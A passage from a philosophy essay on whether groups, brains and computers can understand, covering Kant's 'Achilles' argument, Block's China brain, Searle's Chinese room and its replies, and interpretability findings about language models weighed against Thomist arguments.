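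Only the last requirement applies in every row. Something can have a living body and many images without meeting it, as is true of the girl on Ogden's reading of Averroes.

"Non-embodied" can mean lacking a living, sensing body or lacking matter altogether. Aquinas's angels are non-embodied in both ways, but a computer is non-embodied only in the first, because it is made of matter. His angels therefore do not help to show that a computer could understand. Aquinas denied that any bodily organ could do the work of an intellect, and his reasons would apply to a computer chip as much as to a brain. Anyone who holds that a computer could understand would have to reject those reasons, and with them his case that the girl's own intellect has no organ.

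## Whether parts or collections can think, from Kant to Searle

Suppose Aquinas was wrong about organs, and a brain can understand what a triangle is. The girl's brain has billions of cells, and presumably none of them understands triangles by itself. Philosophers have long argued whether many things together can have a thought that none of them has alone, and what that thought would belong to.

Aquinas held that what a part does counts as done by the whole only if the whole is one being. Such a being can have parts, as the girl has hands and eyes. Some later philosophers held the stricter view that a thinker can have no parts at all.

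### A verse divided among several beings

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) called the argument for this stricter view the "Achilles" of its field, meaning its strongest champion. He sets it out in the *Transcendental Dialectic*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in order to show that it fails. It runs roughly like this:

1. What a composite thing does is the sum of what its parts do.
2. So if a composite thing had a thought, each part would have a part of the thought, and only all the parts together would have the whole.
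3. But if several beings each have one word of a verse, their words never make up the whole verse.
4. So a thought cannot belong to a composite thing.
5. Whatever thinks must therefore be simple, which means that it has no parts.

According to the argument, composite things can have outward effects. A cart, for example, moves because all its parts move. A thought is supposed to be different because it exists within the thinker.

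Step 3 resembles Aristotle's point that only a single thing can tell white from sweet, but a single thing can have parts.

Kant replies that the argument depends on a premise nobody can prove, that many ideas can form one thought only in a subject without parts. The premise isn't true by definition. A thought that consists of many ideas has a collective unity, and by the concept of a thought alone, this unity could come from many substances working together, as a body's motion comes from the motions of its parts. Experience can't establish the premise either, since we can't learn from experience that something must be so.

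Kant also explains why people find the premise so convincing. To imagine a thinking being, we have to put ourselves in its place, and we cannot imagine dividing our own "I" among several subjects, even if we could divide the content of the thought. But "I" seems simple only because it describes nothing about whoever is thinking. We can't infer from this that the thinker has no parts, just as we can't infer that Paris has no streets because the dot marking it on a map has none.

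This reply refutes the proof but does not show that a group can think. Kant does not explain how several beings would have to work together to have a whole verse in mind, and he thinks we cannot know what underlies our thoughts. He adds that a simple soul might not differ from matter, because matter as we perceive it is only an appearance, and whatever lies behind it could be simple and think. We would then have to stop saying that only souls think and return to the ordinary expression that "men think", which is close to Aristotle's advice to say that the human being thinks with the soul. But Kant offers this as a possibility that nobody can confirm, and the thing that thinks would still have no parts.

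William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, gave the example of the verse a more vivid form in 1890. He imagined twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. The men stand in a row or crowd together, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can. James says that there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

James was attacking the theory that a mind consists of tiny units of feeling that add up. In his view, things combine only by acting on something else. Muscle fibres pull together because they all pull on one tendon. If we cut them loose from it, each could contract as strongly as before, but there would be no joint result. Likewise, a hundred feelings packed closely together are still a hundred feelings. If a consciousness of the whole group arose, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. Some curious law of nature might make it appear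 whenever the hundred came together, but the hundred would not be its parts.

James therefore rules out group thinkers less firmly than his example suggests. He denies that the men's twelve thoughts could be parts of one thought, but he doesn't deny that twelve men could cause a new thought to exist. The men are also a poor model of a brain because they do nothing to one another, while brain cells interact constantly, so a fairer test would give the men some work to do together.

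### A nation that runs a mind

Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 Soviet story "The Game", summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, describes such a test. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium. Each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

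The American philosopher Ned Block used a much larger group to argue against functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, no matter what it is made of. For them, pain is the state that tends to result from damage and to cause wincing. *The China Brain* (Block, 1978) discusses a version in which a table lists what a mind does in each state when it receives each input, and anything that follows your table has your mental states.

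Block first imagines a body like yours but with a hollow head. Lights inside the head show what the senses register, buttons move the body, and a card on the wall shows its current state. A crowd of little men works there, each with a single task. One man's task is to press button 191 and change the card to M if light 17 comes on while the card reads G. In the second version, the people of China, then about a billion, replace the little men for an hour. Two-way radios connect them to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it.

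Block says there is at least initial reason to doubt that this system has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything. If the table that describes you includes a headache, functionalists have to say the nation has a headache, even if every citizen feels fine. He thinks this is absurd enough to put the burden of proof on functionalists.

One objection is that the nation would be far too slow to talk to. Block answers that we might meet intelligent creatures who look almost motionless to us until we speed up a film of them. A harder objection is that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel pain than a crowd of people does. Block admits this, but says we know that brains can support feelings because we have both, and that we have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the body's wincing is poor evidence of pain, because somebody designed it to imitate us.

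This is a good reason not to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't show that the nation feels nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole reverses the example by imagining that each of his brain cells is conscious and knows what it is doing. The cells would find it incredible that they produced somebody who understood English by squirting chemicals at one another, and they would be wrong. A citizen of Block's nation may be just as badly placed to judge whether the nation feels anything.

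Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, objected to the size of the example. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their claim that modelling a mind adequately would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> little men. Nobody can imagine such a crowd, so intuitions about it aren't worth much. But that number presumably comes from giving each person one line of the table. An opponent of functionalism could instead give each person the work of one brain cell, which would take only tens of billions of people.

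Block's example, in which many people make up one mind, reverses Averroes's theory that many people share one intellect. Aquinas's rule would count against both. The citizens were complete human beings before the hour began and will be afterwards, so they are many beings, however well they cooperate. A functionalist can reply that brain cells are also many things, and that their organization makes them one thinker. Aquinas would say that an eye or a hand is what it is only as part of a living animal, while a citizen does not depend on the nation in this way. Citizens and cells do differ in this respect, but it is less clear why the difference should matter to whether the whole can think.

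### Whether a brain can understand

Many people would say that the girl's brain understands triangles and that she understands them because it does. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) gave opponents of this view their starting point in section 281 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. He remarks there that we can say only of a living human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees, is blind, has sensations or is conscious.

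His remark is about what gives these words a use. We learn to say that people see from the way they look at things, reach for them and step around them. A brain does none of this, but a dog does, and a robot might. This doesn't reduce seeing to behaviour. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, says that behaviour is only evidence of mental life, but that the fact that it is evidence is part of what words for mental states mean.

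Kenny had applied Wittgenstein's remark to science in a 1971 paper, "The Homunculus Fallacy". He complained that psychologists, physiologists and computer experts were applying words to brains and electrical systems that normally apply to whole people or animals. The crudest version of the fallacy explains how a person sees by supposing that a little man, or homunculus, inside the head looks at a picture, which leaves unexplained how the little man sees. Kenny thought such talk could confuse these researchers' concepts and methods, though people defended it as a harmless teaching device.

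In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made this criticism a recurring theme of their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. According to *Do Brains Think?*, they hold that neuroscientists have repeated René Descartes's error in a new form. Descartes credited an immaterial mind with thinking and neuroscientists now credit the brain, but Bennett and Hacker hold that it is the person who thinks. They regard the claim that brains think as incoherent rather than false, like talk of the East Pole.

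In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) use the term "mereological fallacy", from the Greek word for "part", for ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. Their example is an aeroplane, which flies although its engines do not. Flying is wholly mechanical, so they are not claiming that minds are mysterious. They allow that some words apply to parts, since a leg can hurt, but they think "understands" and "knows" do not. They cite Aristotle, who compares saying that the soul is angry to saying that it weaves.

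Their reason, in the case of knowledge, is that knowing something is an ability, and abilities show in what their owner does. The girl shows that she knows what a triangle is by drawing one or correcting her brother. Her brain enables her to do these things but doesn't do them itself. A scientist might learn a good deal about what she knows from her brain, but this wouldn't show that her brain knows it, just as learning about past weather from tree rings doesn't show that the tree knows about the weather.

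This is convincing as a description of how people ordinarily talk, but the claim that ascribing thought to a part makes no sense is harder to believe. People who have never read any philosophy can readily imagine a brain that goes on thinking in a tank after its body has died. Bennett and Hacker could reply that these people are really imagining the person surviving without a body, and so aren't ascribing thought to a part. But they would still have to admit that we can make sense of a thinker that does nothing anybody can see.

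The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to the book, and Bennett and Hacker report his view to answer it. He agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. He compared parts of the brain to a small child who says her daddy is a doctor without quite knowing what a doctor is. She "sort of" believes it, and part of a brain might likewise sort of believe there is an open door ahead. He thought that stretching words like "believe" in this way had helped scientists form hypotheses and break complicated processes into simpler ones.

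Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can point to her father's office when asked where the doctor is, whereas no part of a brain can point at anything. They joke that brains are also "sort of" oceans, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents. Dennett seems right that scientists may extend a word as long as they say what they mean by it, but his proposal leaves James's problem unsolved. If a thousand parts of the girl's brain each sort of understand triangles, that still doesn't explain how she comes to understand them properly.

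The philosopher John Searle, who thinks that consciousness is a property of the brain, objected that the brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person. If the mistake were about parts and wholes, he argued, we could correct it by ascribing thought to the whole body, but nobody says "my body thinks". Bennett and Hacker reply that the whole is the human being, and that a person's brain is as much a part of her as her legs. They also ask what experiment could show that her brain is conscious, since a neuroscientist can find only that certain brain states occur when *she* is conscious. The first reply answers Searle's point about bodies, but someone could ask the question about experiments of any proposed owner of consciousness.

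Bennett and Hacker agree with Aquinas that it is the girl who understands, but for a different reason. Aquinas says that a man sees because his eye sees, so he attributes the act to the part and then to the whole. Bennett and Hacker say that the man sees with his eye, and they deny that the eye itself sees. They would also have to reject Aquinas's claim that a soul can understand after death.

Bennett and Hacker's charge does not apply to Averroes's shared intellect or to computers, since neither is part of a person. They still say that crediting a computer with thought is a mistake, but not one about parts and wholes. In their view, nothing can calculate unless it grasps concepts and knows the rules it follows, and a computer does this no more than a slide rule does. They give little argument for this, and Wittgenstein's remark does not supply one, since a machine could in principle behave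 like a human being. Searle had tried to give one in 1980.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, most people will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could also answer such questions, using stored information about restaurants.

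Searle has no objection to "weak AI", which uses programs like this as tools for studying the mind. His target is "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He tests this claim by imagining that he does the computer's work himself:

1. Searle sits in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
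2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing. They then give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back.
4. Without his knowing it, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the characters he hands back answers.
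5. In time, his answers become as good as those of a native speaker of Chinese.
6. He also answers questions in English about English stories, in the ordinary way.

A reader outside finds Searle's Chinese answers as good as his English ones. But Searle understands the English and not a word of the Chinese, although he has done everything the computer does. He concludes that no program by itself is enough to make anything understand.

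The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the argument to two premises. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

The characters carry information about hamburgers, as the figure in the sand does about triangles, but only for somebody who can read them. Searle says that computers have syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but not semantics (what the symbols mean). Any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who write the programs and read the results.

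### Memorizing the rules

Schank and his colleagues had not been clear about what was supposed to understand the stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the title of a 1978 paper of Schank's credits the computer with understanding, while the text credits the program. Supporters of what Searle calls the systems reply credit the whole system instead. They agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters.

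Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head, and even work outdoors. The system would contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle infers that the system wouldn't either, because it is now just a part of him. He also finds it hard to believe that the man and some "bits of paper" could together understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't.

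The man's failure to understand does not by itself show that the system inside him fails to understand, since a part can do what the whole does not. The philosopher Jack Copeland says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one. Bennett and Hacker would deny that a module solves anything, but the point can be made with a simpler example, since a wheel can weigh less than an ounce even if the watch it belongs to weighs more.

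Aquinas's view of parts would support Searle's step from the man's not understanding Chinese to no part of him understanding it. On that view, when the whole is one being, a part's act is also the act of the whole. So if something in the man understood Chinese as his eye sees, he would understand Chinese. Since he doesn't, either nothing in him understands it, or whatever does is not a part of him in the way that his eye is.

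Some of Searle's critics take the second option and say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He accuses his critics of assuming what they need to prove. But he makes an assumption too. The man knows only which squiggles to write, and Searle assumes that the Chinese subsystem knows no more than that, though his critics deny that the subsystem is the man.

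Searle also argues that the systems reply would imply that minds are everywhere. His stomach takes in food, processes it and puts something out, so on some description it runs a program, yet nobody thinks it understands. His critics can answer this fairly easily. Anyone matching the contents of a stomach to Chinese sentences would have to make up a new code at each meal to get sensible answers. The room gives sensible answers to new questions under one code, the Chinese language. This shows that the room is a more serious candidate for understanding than a stomach, though not that it understands.

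### A mind that is not the man

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marvin Minsky and, separately, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested another reply as soon as Searle's paper appeared. They accept that neither the man nor the whole system understands Chinese, but argue that a running system can create a new, "virtual" mind distinct from both. Similarly, one games console can run two characters who differ from the console and from each other.

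Cole developed this virtual-mind reply by imagining that people outside the room ask personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not describe Searle's height or breakfast, because they depend on the program and not on him. So if anybody understands the questions, it isn't Searle. Cole adds that one program might answer as both a Chinese speaker and a Korean speaker, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. One system cannot be identical with two minds whose traits conflict, so he concludes that minds are more abstract than the systems that run them.

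Cole shows that if there were any understanding, it would not be the man's, but he does not try to show that there is any. This still weakens Searle's argument, because the man's ignorance is no longer evidence against a mind other than his. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle has not answered this point adequately. But the physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person could produce a disembodied understanding by carrying out a procedure, without that understanding ever entering his own awareness.

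Averroes had similarly separated the girl, who supplies images, from the intellect that uses them to understand. The man in the room contributes less than she does, because the content comes from the program and the stored characters, and he only follows the instructions. But Averroes's intellect is an eternal substance that human beings join, while a virtual mind would stop whenever the man stopped working.

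### Robots, water pipes and the remaining replies

Defenders of the robot reply admit that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is. They would put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could find hamburgers and pick them up. Searle points out that they have already conceded that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, as what he calls its homunculus. He does the same work as before, without knowing that some of the characters he receives now come from the camera and that some he hands out move the robot's arms.

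The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Searle's conclusion went too far. A man shuffling paper is probably the wrong kind of link between a camera and a symbol, but it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. Tim Crane suggested that a man who memorized the rules and then spent time among Chinese people would soon work out what the characters meant. He probably would, but he would be using an understanding he already has.

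Aquinas would presumably agree with Searle that a camera would not make the robot understand. The camera gives the robot something like phantasms, but according to his wall argument, a thing can supply all the content of an act of seeing without itself seeing. Defenders of the robot reply can reject the comparison because it assumes that content is useless without a power to understand. They can say that there is no further power, and that understanding hamburgers just consists in having symbols with the right connections to hamburgers and using them properly.

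In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle replaces the nerve cells with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right answers come out, yet neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Searle now relies not only on what he himself would fail to understand, but also on the thought that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands. Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) had used the same thought when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception, but a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't find an explanation there either.

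The Churchlands compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot be electromagnetic. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anybody to see them. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They blame its method of following rules for symbols, and they think a machine that worked more like a network of nerve cells might do better. They add that the whole brain understands English although no single neuron does. Bennett and Hacker would agree about the neurons but deny that the brain understands English.

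Gradual replacement is a harder case for Searle. Suppose surgeons replace a failing neuron in a man called Otto with an artificial one that behaves identically, which Searle controls by radio from his room, following a program. Then they replace another, and so on. Otto's behaviour never changes. If he ends up understanding nothing, his understanding either stopped at some moment or faded gradually, and in both cases he kept talking normally throughout. Zenon Pylyshyn drew this consequence in 1980, describing someone who would keep speaking as before but "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

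Searle briefly answers three more replies. The first combines the earlier replies in a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves just like a person. Searle agrees that we would naturally credit it with a mind, but only until we learned that a program produced its behaviour. The second is that we know other minds only by behaviour. Searle answers that he is asking what we ascribe to other people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. That is fair, though it leaves him without a test for whether a machine understands. The third is that engineers may one day build devices with whatever causes understanding in the brain. Searle agrees, but says that strong AI would then have given up its claim about programs.

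### What would have to be one being

Searle denies that manipulating symbols gives anything the power to understand, and he concludes from the man's case that the power is absent. Defenders of the systems reply say that it is present but belongs to something other than the man. Aquinas's rule adds that whatever has the power must be one being.

| Proposed owner | Is it one being, by Aquinas's rule? |
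|---|---|
| The man in the room | Yes, but he doesn't understand Chinese |
| The man with his rule book and paper | No, they are separate things that he uses |
| The man after memorizing the rules | Yes, but he is the same man and still doesn't understand |
| A virtual mind | Only if something makes it more than an arrangement of other things |
| A robot with a computer inside | Probably not, because its parts exist before anyone assembles them |

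The rule counts most strongly against the original systems reply, because a man and a rule book are no more one being than a sailor and a ship are. At most, the system could understand Chinese in the way that two men carry a table, with each doing part of the work. But the man doesn't understand the Chinese, and a book can't understand anything.

Defenders of a virtual mind could borrow a better answer from Aristotle and say that the mind is the organization of the running system, as the soul is the form of a living body. Asking which object the mind is would then be as pointless as asking whether wax and its shape are one thing. Aquinas would reply that a human soul makes a body one living thing, whereas a program only arranges things that already exist. The defenders could answer that this is an assumption about living bodies, and that good organization might be all the unity a thinker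 needs. Kant's objection to the Achilles argument gives them some support, since nobody has proved that a thought needs more unity than things have when they work together.

The comparison between Searle and Aquinas is also limited because Searle draws a stronger conclusion. Aquinas and Averroes agree that understanding takes place and disagree about whose it is. Aquinas starts from the obvious fact that this man understands and argues that the power to understand must be in him. Searle starts from the equally obvious fact that this man does *not* understand Chinese and argues that there is no understanding of Chinese in the room at all. The reply that something other than the man understands is therefore a direct objection to Searle, but it leaves Aquinas's wall argument intact, since Aquinas already grants that the shared intellect would understand.

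Aquinas and Searle also give nearly opposite accounts of what has the power to understand. Aquinas thinks that no bodily organ could understand a universal idea, so the power must belong to an immaterial soul. Searle thinks that brains cause understanding, much as leaves carry out photosynthesis, and that anything else that understood would need causal powers equal to a brain's. He accepts that a machine can think, because he counts people as machines.

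Searle's problem resembles Aquinas's difficulty with the soul's independence. Because people understand, he infers that brains have special causal powers, but he cannot say which features of a brain provide them. He allows that Martians with different brains might understand too, and calls this an empirical question. But while biologists can test a plant for chlorophyll, Searle does not say what anyone would test for in a Martian.

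## Language models: representations and the power to understand

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are easier to examine than Searle's Martians, because researchers can record the numbers a model computes and change them to see what happens. The models also differ from Searle's room, where the man followed rules somebody had written for the purpose. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that nobody programs a model like Claude directly. It learns its strategies for solving problems by training on large amounts of data, and Anthropic does not understand most of them.

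A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, and another component processes the information at each position separately. The changing lists are the model's internal states. The model uses the last of them to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next.

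These internal states are representations at least in the weak sense that they carry information. A printed page about triangles also carries information, but it is like Aquinas's wall, because only a reader understands its content. A language model would be like the page if researchers could read facts off its internal states but those states did not affect what it did. An animal looking at a wall, by contrast, uses the likeness in its sight to avoid walking into the wall. To tell whether a model is more like the wall or the animal, we first need to know whether it uses its representations or merely contains them.

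### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person might, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or it might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in its training text.

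Individual units in the model are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers therefore built a more readable imitation of the model, with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers labelled the features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced how they affect one another. In the imitation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, features for "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital, and together these lead to "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut working at the same time.

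An imitation can mislead, so they tested these results by changing the internal states of the original model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

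The last result is the most informative because it shows that the model was using its own representation in this case. When the Texas state was replaced with one for California, the model continued the calculation as before and gave California's capital. If the Texas state had been only a by-product, replacing it would not have changed the answer. By contrast, painting a wall changes what animals see when they look at it, but not what the wall does.

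The researchers' method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say the examples prove that certain mechanisms exist but don't show how often the model relies on them.

The Dallas experiment shows that the model, unlike a wall, uses its representations, but even a perfect version of the experiment would not show that the model understands anything. A mechanical adding machine carries a one from the units to the tens. If somebody turns the carrying wheel by hand, the total changes accordingly, so the machine uses its representation of the carried digit, yet few people think it understands addition. The result would not surprise Averroes, since in his theory the girl's brain constantly uses its images without grasping what a triangle is.

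### Whether the right organization is the power

Texas is one particular place, while Aquinas and Averroes were arguing about universal ideas. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that models also have general representations. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing or property.
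- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule.

Their main example of the conceptual kind is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in another Claude model. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and its strongest activations are all for this bridge. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

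Evidence for principled understanding began when a researcher went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. The model had long seemed only to memorize its training examples, but with further training it suddenly started doing well on examples it had not seen. When this happens, a model's internal complexity typically falls, as if a short rule had replaced a long list of cases.

These findings bear on Averroes's claim that whatever a body receives becomes particular in it. The transit feature is a particular state of a particular machine, but it isn't about any particular tunnel. If it represents transit infrastructure at all, then a body can have general content.

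Functionalists would go further and say that having the power to understand just is being organized in the right way. Their best argument is that it's hard to see what else the power could be. The girl recognizes triangles in any position, draws conclusions about ones she hasn't seen and corrects her brother's mistakes. Suppose a machine could do all this using internal states that connect the cases as hers do. Anyone who says it still lacks the power ought to explain what the power would add.

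In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) reply that we can explain everything such systems do as the processing of signs by rules, so we needn't credit them with understanding. This is a fair warning against inferring understanding from behaviour. But a complete account of the girl's nerve cells might also explain her movements without mentioning triangles, and nobody would conclude from this that she doesn't understand triangles.

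A harder problem for functionalists is that the organization is patchy. Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorized fragments and crude word statistics work alongside the better mechanisms, as the shortcut did in the Dallas case. People also recite answers they haven't worked out, but Aquinas could say that a boy who does not yet understand circles still has the power to understand them. Finding the right organization for state capitals does not show that a model has such a general power. That power might be the model's capacity to acquire such organization, in which case training would be at least as important as any finished feature.

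In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic published evidence that language models have a global workspace, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the brain, a global workspace is a proposed system that makes a small part of what the brain is processing available for many uses at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe and reason about, unlike the adjustments that keep her upright. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers measured how a model's internal states affect its later output across many contexts to identify the concepts it is "poised to verbalize". These concepts formed a distinct set, which the researchers call the J-space, and this set met all five of their conditions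 for a workspace.

This helps functionalists more than the Dallas study does, because someone who understands a thing can usually use that understanding in several ways. But the method identifies states by their effect on the model's later output. It can show that a representation is available for report, but an opponent can still ask whether anything understands the report.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* says that the company invited comments from experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report exchanging several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the team was still revising its report, partly in response. Their scrutiny is useful, but it's not the same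 as another laboratory repeating the experiments.

### Klima on concepts and matter

Gyula Klima, a philosopher at Fordham University, thinks that no computer can do what the girl does when she first forms the idea of a triangle. Klima (2022), in *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural*, bases this on an argument from Aquinas about natural representations, which arise from the influence of things on a knower and not from convention:

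1. If a natural representation is material, it is singular.
2. Some of the intellect's natural representations are universal, and so not singular.
3. So some of the intellect's natural representations are not material.

Klima defends step 1 by looking at the senses. When the girl looks at the figure in the sand, the pattern of activity in her eye records the figure's location and apparent size, which is possible because the eye itself takes up space. So the physical features of the organ make her image an image of *this* triangle. To represent every triangle, she has to leave out location and size, and Klima argues that only something without spatial features of its own could hold the resulting representation.

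John Buridan, a fourteenth-century Paris philosopher, objected that a thirsty horse wants water in general, not a particular bucket of it, even though its appetite is bodily. Klima answers that the horse is merely indifferent between buckets. Similarly, a snapshot of an egg may not reveal which egg it shows, but it is still a picture of only one. A universal idea of an egg applies to eggs that nobody has seen and excludes a marble egg that looks just the same. Forming such an idea therefore means gaining information, unlike blurring a picture, which only loses it.

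Klima concludes that information in a computer, like a printed word, can be universal only by depending on human ideas. He accepts that a computer can combine signs by rules and work out what the combinations mean from the meanings of their parts. But he holds that it cannot form a new simple concept, one that is not a combination of concepts it already has.

The features inside language models are an awkward case for step 1. They are material and do not seem to be conventional, since nobody decided what they would stand for. Yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature distinguishes that bridge from similar ones, just as an idea of eggs should exclude marble eggs, and the transit feature covers an open-ended range of cases. A model that suddenly succeeds on new examples has also gained something that a blurred picture lacks.

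Klima could answer that these models' generality is borrowed, because they learned from texts in which people had already expressed universal ideas. That answer has some force, but the girl also learned a great deal from her teacher, and her understanding is still her own. To show that a machine could never make borrowed content its own, Klima has to rely on step 1, which the features call into question.

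The mathematics that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in October 2026 looks like a more direct test. It consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with formal proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

New theorems don't refute Klima, even if every result is correct. A proof can reach a surprising conclusion by combining familiar concepts, which he says computers can do. New mathematical concepts would seldom count against him either, because mathematicians usually define them in terms of old ones. A simple concept, in his sense, is more like a child's first idea of a dog, and he admits that people don't normally call forming such a concept creative.

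But Klima also claims more broadly that AI will never be creative in the way people are, because the analogies we use to extend our concepts depend on those simple concepts. Suppose one of the proofs relies on an analogy between two fields that no mathematician had noticed, and mathematicians go on to use it. A defender of Klima could still say that the machine only rearranged human ideas, and that the analogy became an idea when somebody read the proof. Nothing in the proof would contradict this, since a formal check shows that a proof is valid, not that its producer understood it. But if no success by a machine could count against Klima's claim, then no failure can support it, and the claim depends entirely on the argument about matter.

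### Whether an artefact can have a power of its own

A different Thomist argument starts from the fact that a computer is an artefact. An oak grows and heals by a form of its own, while a bed is wood that a carpenter has arranged. If a thing's powers come from its form, and a computer is only arranged metal and silicon, then the computer has no form that could give it a power to understand.

We design artefacts to achieve particular ends, but Crespo (2024) argues in *Does AI Think?* that only natural beings have ends of their own and can come up with new ones. He concedes that AI thinks if thinking is just turning data into signs and processing them, but he follows Aristotle in holding that thinking means grasping what things are.

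Training makes the comparison with a bed less exact. A carpenter decides where every board goes, but Anthropic's engineers did not program the step from Dallas to Texas. They did choose the training target, so a Thomist can say that the purpose is still theirs. But it can't matter very much that a thing got its powers from something else, since Aquinas's angels get theirs from God and still understand for themselves.

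Aquinas's method is a bigger problem for the artefact argument, because he infers a thing's powers from what it does, and its form from its powers. Someone who follows this method should look at what a language model does before deciding what its form allows. The Thomist would have to show that the model's output is not really an act of understanding, and could not show this just by pointing out that the model is an artefact.

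An essay in Public Discourse (2024) tries to show this. Its author, a philosopher, had taught a seminar on Aquinas's writing about angels and modern papers on AI. The essay compares a chatbot's text to an echo in a cave, which is not the rocks speaking. On this view, a chatbot only recombines our representations, without aiming to grasp the world or having any purposes of its own.

The echo is a poor comparison for the Dallas case, because an echo only repeats what it is given, while the model answers "Austin" to a prompt about Dallas. The essay's discussion of angels also gives its argument little support. Aquinas thought that angels who appear to people only produce sounds like speech, because real speech needs a living body. The author thinks chatbots imitate speech in the same way. But those angels understand perfectly well, so something can imitate speech and still understand.

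The claim about purposes is more serious. The girl wants to know whether her proof works, and she will start again if it doesn't. If a language model only continues whatever text it receives, it may have no such concern for the truth. Aquinas would consider this good evidence that it has no intellect, because he thinks that anything with an intellect also has a will. But the argument would be circular if it assumed that the model has no purposes because it doesn't understand, so the lack of purposes would need separate evidence.

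### Skill, credit and interpretation

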